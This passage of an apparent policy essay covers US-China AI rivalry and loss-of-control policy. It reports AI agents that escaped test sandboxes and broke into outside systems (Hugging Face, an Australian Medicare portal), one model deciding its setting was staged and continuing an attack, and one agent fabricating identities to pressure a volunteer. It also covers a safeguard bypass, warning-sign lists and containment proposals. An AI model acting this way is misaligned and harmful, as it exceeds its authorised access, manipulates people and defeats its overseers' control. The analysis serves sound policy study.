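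Their opponents were often in the same party. Matt Pottinger, who had worked for Trump and had made the case for chip controls with Dario Amodei, told Congress in January 2026 that the Trump administration was on the wrong track. Inside the government, Rubio and Lutnick reportedly advised Trump not to offer China Nvidia's newest chips when he met Xi in October 2025. Lutnick favored selling older chips but not the best ones, which suggests that the dispute was partly about how large a lead to keep. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored a bill to let Congress block chip sales as it can block arms sales, and his committee approved it by a wide margin in January 2026.

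Much of the disagreement is about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail to hold China back while shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market. But if an intelligence explosion is a few years away, every advanced chip in China could run automated researchers at the decisive moment, and no amount of revenue would make up for that. Progress since December 2025 has strengthened the second argument, because AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research.

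The theory of dependence works only if Chinese companies keep buying American chips instead of replacing them, and the Chinese government has spent years trying to make sure they don't. It discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in early 2026 it was slow to let the H200 in. China could also train its models on American chips while it develops its own chips, in which case America would lose part of its lead and gain only a temporary customer.

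The sales are strong evidence about the administration's priorities. A government that believed AGI was near, and that the first country to reach it would dominate the world, would hardly sell its only serious rival the equipment to build it. Trump may have doubted one of those beliefs, or he may have cared more about trade. China had shown in the autumn of 2025 that it could cut off the rare earths that American factories need, which gave Washington a reason unrelated to AI to make concessions.

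Policy was mixed afterward. In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers, while American companies could still apply for licenses to ship H200s to China itself. By then the White House had ordered two American models offline and opened talks with Beijing.

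## 2025–2026: The evidence on whether China is racing to AGI

The case for racing depends on the claim that China is trying to reach AGI, or soon will. The U.S.-China Commission offered little evidence for this in 2024. More evidence is available now, but the government's aims, the companies' aims and the country's computing power support different conclusions.

### What the government wants

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution think tank, wrote in testimony to the House China committee on April 16, 2026, that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to make the rest of the economy more productive (Chan 2026). He cited China's 2017 national AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative, both meant to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices.

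A month earlier, Chan had argued in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. They design models that use only part of their network for each word, which saves computing power. They also give models away, and by March 2026 other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the USCC. One Chinese company said it had made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

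Chan thinks China does have a crash program, but its goal is to build nearly the whole chip supply chain at home. He calls it "Manhattan Project-like". A government that secretly wanted AGI would need such a program, but so would one that wanted robots and less exposure to American sanctions, so the program is weak evidence for either motive. Chan thinks American export controls did much to speed up the program.

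Hawks cite state money and military interest as evidence of a race. The joint House report of November 2026 found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power help leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses, and it has an annex on the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Chan agrees that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense. This is good evidence that a Chinese lead would have military consequences, but weaker evidence of a race to AGI, because one would also expect subsidies and military contracts from a government that wanted useful AI and many customers for it.

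Public plans can't rule out a secret decision, of course, and Beijing could change its mind.

### What the companies want

Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions in an industry that talks about it less than Silicon Valley does. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, a figure the American Enterprise Institute had cited to argue against a moratorium on superintelligence. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, which is roughly nine times as much per company as Alibaba's annual average of about $18 billion.

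Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced that it puts AGI above its other goals, while some companies in both countries are trying to build it. In this respect the two countries look more alike than hawks on either side usually admit. Chinese companies' ambitions are still the American hawks' best evidence about China's aims. If the Communist Party decided to pursue AGI, experienced teams would already be working on it, and the Party could order them to pool their chips more easily than Washington could order American companies to.

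### How DeepSeek and Kimi K3 changed views in Washington

DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic in American markets in January 2025, according to CyberScoop. That April, the House China committee published a report on the company. It put America's lead at about three months, not the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully trained on the output of American models. It wanted tighter export controls and preparations in case they failed.

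The American lead then grew again. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from October 2026, compares the best American and Chinese models using an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when DeepSeek released R1, then rose to about 9 by November 2025. In April 2026 the US government's testing center, CAISI, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

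Such estimates reassured officials until July 16, 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites and cost 40 percent less than the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that built their models on "theft", and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

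K3 did less well in government tests of its hacking ability. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart had it attack a simulated corporate network. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. The best models did so about 20 times. These tests cover only hacking, so K3 could be closer to the frontier in other work.

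Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, thought Moonshot's K3 showed China becoming more dependent on American technology. The White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, with data taken from American laboratories. K3 is too big for an ordinary computer, so most users would have to run it on American chips in the cloud.

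### How many months behind

The size of the gap remained uncertain after K3. The blogger Zvi guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*. Mahmood (2026), a hawkish witness at the same hearing as Chan, cited the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap since 2023. Dan Wang, a writer on China, gave a later figure in *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

| Date | Chinese models | Estimated lag | Source |
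|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek | About 3 months | House committee, in HSToday |
| January 2026 | Average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI, in Mahmood |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI, in Digital Watch |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 | Zvi |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 6–8 months | McGuire, in Council on Foreign Relations |
| November 2026 | Leading laboratories | 6–9 months | Wang, in Freedom Frequency |

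Estimates of the American lead differ partly because people measure different things. In the same month that CAISI tested DeepSeek's model, a Stanford report said China had "nearly erased" the lead (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*). Two models can score similarly on a test and still be many months apart, particularly if the test has become easy for both. Companies also tend to publish the results that make their models look good.

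The estimates in the table agree that China is months behind. That lag alone doesn't show whether China is trying to reach AGI first or only wants to sell a cheaper version of the same technology.

### What China can afford

The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used the number and size of cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

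Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, and it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the top of the estimated range, it would have about an eighth. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

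Wang estimated that the United States as a whole has about seven times as much computing power as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the ratio at nine to one. The gap in chip production is larger: Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* Chinese laboratories make up some of the difference with smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

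A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and more automated researchers, but its research doesn't speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and that this makes its research about 1.9 times faster. If these estimates are right, China is badly placed to win a race in which AI does the research. Chan told Congress that if everything depended on computing power and AGI, America "would hold the decisive advantage".

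China has strengths that could narrow the gap. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centers face delays in getting electricity. Its chipmakers hope to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. Beijing could also concentrate its chips in one project, and the number of chips in that project would matter more for AGI than the national total.

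### The House report and the copying problem

On November 20, 2026, two House committees issued a report on Chinese open-weight models that offered an explanation of how China stays only months behind the United States with so much less computing power. The committees began investigating in April and looked at where the models came from and why American companies use them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

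The two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They argued that America is racing to build superintelligence while Beijing uses stolen AI capabilities to catch up, win customers and make them dependent. This is a more alarming version of Chan's account, and it describes China as competing for markets more than racing to AGI.

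The chairmen also wrote that nobody could assume Chinese models were still "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their example was a Zhipu model that, in September, reportedly matched the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month lead is still close to six months, but it is not a safe one, because Zhipu's model is open-weight and removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars.

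Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of copying. According to SCSP's report, they cover at least 44.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million of the exchanges to operators tied to Alibaba. Customers often reached Claude through "transfer stations", relays that hide where a request comes from. The Chinese company MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

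These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and they don't show how much the copying helped. SCSP warns that the closing gap does not prove that copying was the cause. Chan told the committee that copying can improve a model only up to a point and that Chinese laboratories have made real discoveries. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek trained it. He expects that ending the copying would slow China but not stop it.

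### A faster frontier may speed China up

If copying does keep China close, American racing also speeds up China's progress to AGI. Suppose America would reach AGI in 24 months and China six months later, in month 30. If an American crash program cuts the 24 months to 12 and the lag stays the same, China reaches AGI in month 18. America's lead is still six months, but China has AGI a year earlier, and both countries have had a year less to learn how to control it.

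A hawk could argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead of a few months matters more when AI is improving faster. Zvi made a similar point about K3, writing that China was fewer months behind than before but that "the months are denser now".

The lag might also grow when it matters most, because a company whose AI had begun to speed up its own research could keep its best model for internal use. Chinese developers couldn't train on that model's answers, so they would have to steal it or work out the methods themselves. Parrack doubts that American laboratories are on track to keep out a determined government.

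The hawks' main answer is to stop the copying. Fedasiuk thinks a ban on the technique would be unenforceable, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and American laboratories use the same method on their own models. He would instead sanction companies for industrial-scale fraud. McGuire doubts that Washington can fully prevent copying, so he would cut China off from American computing power, which China needs for the parts of training it can't copy. The House report recommends information sharing about attacks, penalties for illicit copying, and American open models cheap enough to compete. In July, Anthropic again called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

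In November 2026, Washington and the AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and copying at the same time (Parekh, 2026). By the end of the month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. That would be a wider gap than most estimates since K3.

Cutting China off also gives it more reason to make its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, according to Chan, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent. If China runs more of its AI on Huawei's chips, Washington will be less able to slow it down by withholding Nvidia's.

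## 2024–2026: Washington think tanks treat loss of control as a security threat

How close China is to the United States in AI matters less if neither country can control what it builds. AI researchers raised this problem long before officials did. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The State Department took up the idea only in late 2021, in the bureau that tries to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

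### Gladstone's report for the State Department

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run a four-person company called Gladstone AI, began briefing officials on AI risks in 2021. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. But in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation asked for bids on a study that could help it decide whether to add AI to the threats it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

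The resulting plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), came out in early 2024. It drew on thirteen months of conversations with more than 200 people: American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, security experts, AI safety groups and contacts inside the leading laboratories, some of them informal. Mark Beall is the former Pentagon official who later told Congress that America was in two races with China.

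They warned that somebody could use advanced AI as a weapon, and that humans could lose control of it. They defined loss of control as a future system becoming "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They gave no probability and called the degree of risk highly uncertain. They said competition between companies was making both dangers worse, and feared that countries would join in and start an "AGI arms race".

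Their remedies went much further than anything Washington had considered. They proposed that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, perhaps just above what GPT-4 had needed. A new agency would license training runs below that limit. The government would also consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for offenders. Later, it would seek an international agency to check that other countries followed similar rules.

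The three authors borrowed a measure from nuclear nonproliferation, where "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, it is how long someone would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best in existence. In their example, regulators would keep everyone at least 18 months from matching GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. If a better algorithm then halved the computing required, the same chips could train such a model in nine months, so the rules would have to tighten. The authors admitted that controlling chips might eventually become impractical for this reason.

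Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the cap without an outside shock. He also wondered whether a ban on open models would just move their developers to Europe. The computer scientist David Bader saw "a lot of hype" alongside real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the report but thought that it would not persuade an informed sceptic and that its computing limits were too strict.

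Mowshowitz had a point, because 200 conversations can show what insiders fear but not whether a model will escape. The cap also looks worse in hindsight, since companies have trained many models far beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and a law forbidding them would have blocked a great deal of useful AI.

The State Department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult. Beall had left the company to start a political group supporting AI safety legislation, and the group launched on the day the report became public. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* called the timing strange. Jeremie Harris replied that the government had asked Gladstone for neutral technical analysis and that the company had taken no outside funding.

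Edouard Harris rejected the argument that American laboratories could not spare time for safety because China would catch up. He called this "an illusion", saying that China routinely stole the laboratories' work and that they had no real lead to protect. But fear of losing control did not make Harris, his brother or Beall simply oppose competition. The brothers went on to write *America's Superintelligence Project*, about how to secure a government effort to build superintelligence, and Beall still wanted America to win the commercial and military race.

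### Planning for an emergency

Other analysts also addressed loss of control but did not recommend the cap. In June 2024, a primer from CNAS (2024) listed loss of control among several technical problems that could lead to an AI catastrophe. A month later, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used it as one of three scenarios for judging whether the federal government could detect and respond to an AI threat. The paper based its approach on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, in which officials prepare without knowing when or how a threat will arrive.

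RAND had already listed rogue AI among its five hard problems. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examine what would happen after a failure. They define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They are concerned that as AI spreads through infrastructure and essential services, one failure could disrupt many of them.

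Somani and colleagues found gaps at each stage of a response. Governments and companies have not agreed on which warning signs to look for, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Companies have no common threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Firewalls and malware detection may not contain an AI that has already gained control of substantial resources unnoticed. Somani and colleagues want a shared definition, protection for whistleblowers, better tracking of computing power and prepared ways to contain a system quickly. They also suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

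Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that spies use to warn of an attack. Steven Kelly had been an FBI agent and a cybersecurity director at the National Security Council before joining the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). An analyst who uses the method first lists the things an enemy would do before attacking, such as moving fuel to the border, and then looks for evidence of them. The IST list for AI has seven entries:

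- scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that looked right in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drifting away from its intended behavior over time

Analysts then rate the situation from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where controls have failed and harm is widespread. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think humans are more likely to lose control gradually, as AI gains influence over the economy and decisions, than in one dramatic escape. They do not estimate the odds, but argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority.

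Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the London-based safety group Apollo Research, distinguish three grades of loss of control by severity and duration. They would limit where a model is used, what tools it has and what it may do without approval, because nobody can yet guarantee that it has the right goals.

| Study | What counts as loss of control | Path to national harm | Likelihood | Main request |
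|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | AGI escapes every attempt to contain it | It outmaneuvers its makers and may turn on people | No figure | A cap on training, licenses and contingency plans |
| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI | Failures spread through essential services | No figure; "increasingly plausible" | Shared warning signs, reporting and containment plans |
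| Stix and colleagues, 2025 | Three grades, from a deviation to a permanent loss | AI has so much access that one fault does lasting damage | No figure | Limits on AI's access and permissions |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | The operator can't prevent, limit or reverse the outcome | Influence builds up, then events outrun people | No figure; 5% would justify action | Monitoring, with responses agreed in advance |

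In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them. Outsiders rarely see this internal use, and a government that tests only released products would miss the period when a new model is least understood.

### What security practitioners expect

None of the four studies in the table quantified the danger, but between April 30 and July 15, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked 111 practitioners to do so, 87 percent of whom had worked for the U.S. government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

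They did not consider it the main threat. Asked to pick their top three, 72 percent chose deliberate misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, and 39 percent chose people gradually ceding decisions to AI. While 87 percent put the chance of losing control at 10 percent or higher, only one in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 that high, so many must expect a loss of control to be limited or recoverable.

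The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports respondents' estimates of the risk of catastrophe and the most risk they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit.

The survey suggests that some people in the security community hold these views, but it is weaker evidence that the views are typical. IST recruited people through its own contacts and their suggestions, and 111 of the 350 it invited took part. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to respond. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the project.

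### The cases of 2026

The day after the survey closed, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but the models got out and looked for information that would help them finish the task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. One of the models was unreleased, a situation the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had warned about.

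Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. An evaluation partner had left the internet connected by mistake, while Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation. In one run, the model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but decided that the setting was staged and continued. Software from that run ended up on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

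In August the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorized actions by agents it was testing, 15 of them by one Anthropic model. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code, but the volunteer refused.

By September 26, OpenAI had notified over 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) that the agents had reached data on some American government websites. On October 16, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest cases involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. The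 new cases brought its published total to 19, most from May or June.

The Australian case caused the most diplomatic trouble. On June 18, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing old activity and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after it happened.

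OpenAI reported the incident by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and others, officials read the email on September 11, informed Australia's cyber intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its early findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company, but his own government had also been slow. RAND had described this gap a year earlier: there was no agreed point at which an incident becomes an emergency and no set way to report one.

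### Whether these were losses of control

Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. Under RAND's definition, human oversight clearly failed to constrain the agents, though the results were far from catastrophic. Under Gladstone's, there was no loss of control, because Hugging Face detected and contained its intruder. The similarly strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would also exclude the incidents.

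The choice of definition matters for law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department evaluate AI for loss of control. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the bill's definition includes a system acting against instructions or beyond its intended scope. That would cover most of the 2026 cases, and probably many trivial ones. A narrow definition would exclude the trivial cases but might not apply until it was too late to act.

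IST rated the July and August incidents Level 2 of 5, but its own scale arguably supports a higher rating. Two or more warning signs in the same system can indicate Level 3, and IST found three in the British case. IST could answer that these were tests in which staff had deliberately switched off some safeguards. But the agents acted on real people and real computers, and OpenAI's later disclosures made the incidents look less isolated.

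Sceptics can fairly blame much of this on careless people. In all the cases IST examined, someone had disabled some safety filters, nobody was watching live, and the agents had a route to the internet. The agents seemed fixated on finishing their tasks and showed no sign of seeking power. CSET's study of past harm, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, lists failures of human oversight separately from failures of the AI, and warns that rules aimed only at models could neglect the human failures.

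These cases are still concerning even though they resulted from carelessness, because companies in a race are likely to be careless and a more capable model would do more damage after the same mistake. An agent that will break into a foreign government's server to complete an assignment could cause a crisis even if gaining power isn't its goal.

### What the security framing adds and distorts

Unlike most AI researchers, security agencies routinely rehearse emergencies, decide in advance who calls whom, and investigate afterward. After the Hugging Face breach, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Federal investigators with legal powers would have examined a plane crash, but OpenAI itself hired the two outside groups that assessed the models' behavior. One of them, METR, stressed that its short review was not a full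 investigation into the cause.

Intelligence agencies could also watch for failures abroad. Gladstone had proposed an AI observatory to keep the government up to date on the field, and RAND wanted better tracking of computing power. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, the US government would want to know before the model reached American networks.

The military has a different kind of influence, because it can refuse to buy a system it can't test. Respondents to IST's survey complained that the government has no independent way to check how an AI behaves before using it for critical missions. Their complaint is a practical objection to Pete Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. A commander who can't predict what an agent will do has a military reason not to use it, whatever he thinks about superintelligence.

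The warning method transfers less well. An army massing at the border is a useful warning because it is unusual. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had already found evidence of all seven of their warning signs by February 2026, so their list does little to distinguish a bad month from a normal one. Counting incidents helps, but the count depends on how hard companies look. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because another incident had led it to search its records. The count can therefore rise because a company has become more honest, even if the danger has not grown.

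Secrecy is another problem. Outsiders could judge the 2026 cases because Hugging Face, Anthropic and the British institute published detailed accounts. A classified AGI project would probably have kept the same events secret, even from other laboratories about to make the same mistake. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the government is being cautious or using its power arbitrarily. When Washington ordered two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer objected to the "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

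People trained to look for enemies may also mistake a rogue AI's actions for an enemy's attack. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game prepared to confront China when rogue AI was to blame. The Medicare breach shows how this could happen in reality. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have found an intruder working from an American company's computers, and would have struggled to believe an email 84 days later saying that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

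### Safeguards for the race, or a reason to stop

Most of these studies recommend safeguards without proposing changes to the race itself. RAND's emergency planning work does not call for slower AI development, and IST says its aim is human control, not one country's advantage. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) comes closer to addressing the race because it also studies AI that does AI research. In a report listed with its *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, IAPS wants developers to direct a sufficient share of that automated research toward security, which would change what the race produces without ending it.

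In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats safeguards as part of the competition. He thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it copes with them. Hawks can easily accept this argument, because American hospitals and power companies that recover quickly from a rogue AI agent can adopt AI sooner than Chinese ones that don't.

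Others think even the concern about safety is excessive. One respondent to IST's survey complained that leaders' focus on risk "limits our ability to innovate". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes the instinct to treat open models as inherently dangerous. Its *Model Panic* notes that in June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released an open model within one percentage point of leading American ones, at about a fifth of the price. This is a strong objection to Gladstone's proposed ban on open weights, because Chinese developers would keep publishing theirs, but it has little bearing on whether a laboratory can control an agent it does not release.

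Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book against building superintelligence, drew the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face breach. He called it "a warning shot to not make them smarter", which he thought would probably take global collaboration (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). Some of IST's respondents wanted to win the competition, while others preferred arms control even if it made America's AI less capable.

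The case for relying on safeguards alone is fairly good for the agents of 2026. Live monitoring and a properly closed network would probably have stopped most of the known incidents, and neither would reduce a laboratory's lead by much. The case is weaker for systems that can tell when people are watching them or find a way out of a network their designers believed was closed. RAND found that containment may fail once an AI has gained enough resources undetected. In that situation an emergency plan would be of little use, and the only safeguard left would be not having built the system yet.

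## 2026: Washington halts two models and opens talks with Beijing

In June 2026 the US government took two of the country's most capable AI models out of use for 18 days because it feared that people could get around their safeguards. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic now needed a license to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any "foreign person". Rasser points out that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

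Anthropic had released Fable to the public that week, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Fable is a limited version of Mythos, which Anthropic had offered to only a few customers because it feared that hackers would misuse it. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Lutnick's letter followed about a day later. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the flaw was narrow, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

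The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rules suit blueprints and source code better than a chatbot, because a foreigner who sends Fable a question gets only an answer, while the model stays on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

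Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable stayed off. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced on his blog. Mythos, the more dangerous model, presumably came back first because defenders need strong hacking tools too. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, later gave the UN Security Council an example of this need. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company that summer, the safeguards on closed American models kept his team from using them for defense, so it used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

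Rasser, the former CIA officer at Eric Schmidt's institute, objected to the procedure more than the aim, so he called for a permanent review agency. He also described how, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a senior Pentagon official had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex", which could make the order look like retaliation. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on that suspicion. The Commerce Department's spokesman, Benno Kass, said the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

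### Stopping a model without slowing the race

The June order is evidence that Washington did not put reaching AGI above all its other goals. The order halted a leading laboratory's newest models over one reported flaw, and did so in the same month that the Chinese company Zhipu released an open model close to the leading American ones.

But the order restricted who could use two finished models and did not limit the training of new ones. A hawk mainly concerned with keeping American technology away from rivals could support it, but it offered little to someone worried about loss of control, since a laboratory could keep developing a model that foreigners weren't allowed to use.

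The order showed how quickly a government can stop a model. After one letter on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic complied and took both models offline that night, which it could do because they ran on servers it controlled. A government could not stop an open-weight model this way once people had downloaded it. An agreement that relied on switching off dangerous models would therefore work much better for closed American models than for the open ones that Chinese companies publish.

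### Two texts of one agreement

Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 23–25, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials from both had discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024.

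China's foreign ministry led its side at the Geneva meeting. This time, AI came up during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva mostly lacked. But either government could suspend the AI talks because of a dispute over tariffs or chips.

Trump played down the prospects. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his meeting with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".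 Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

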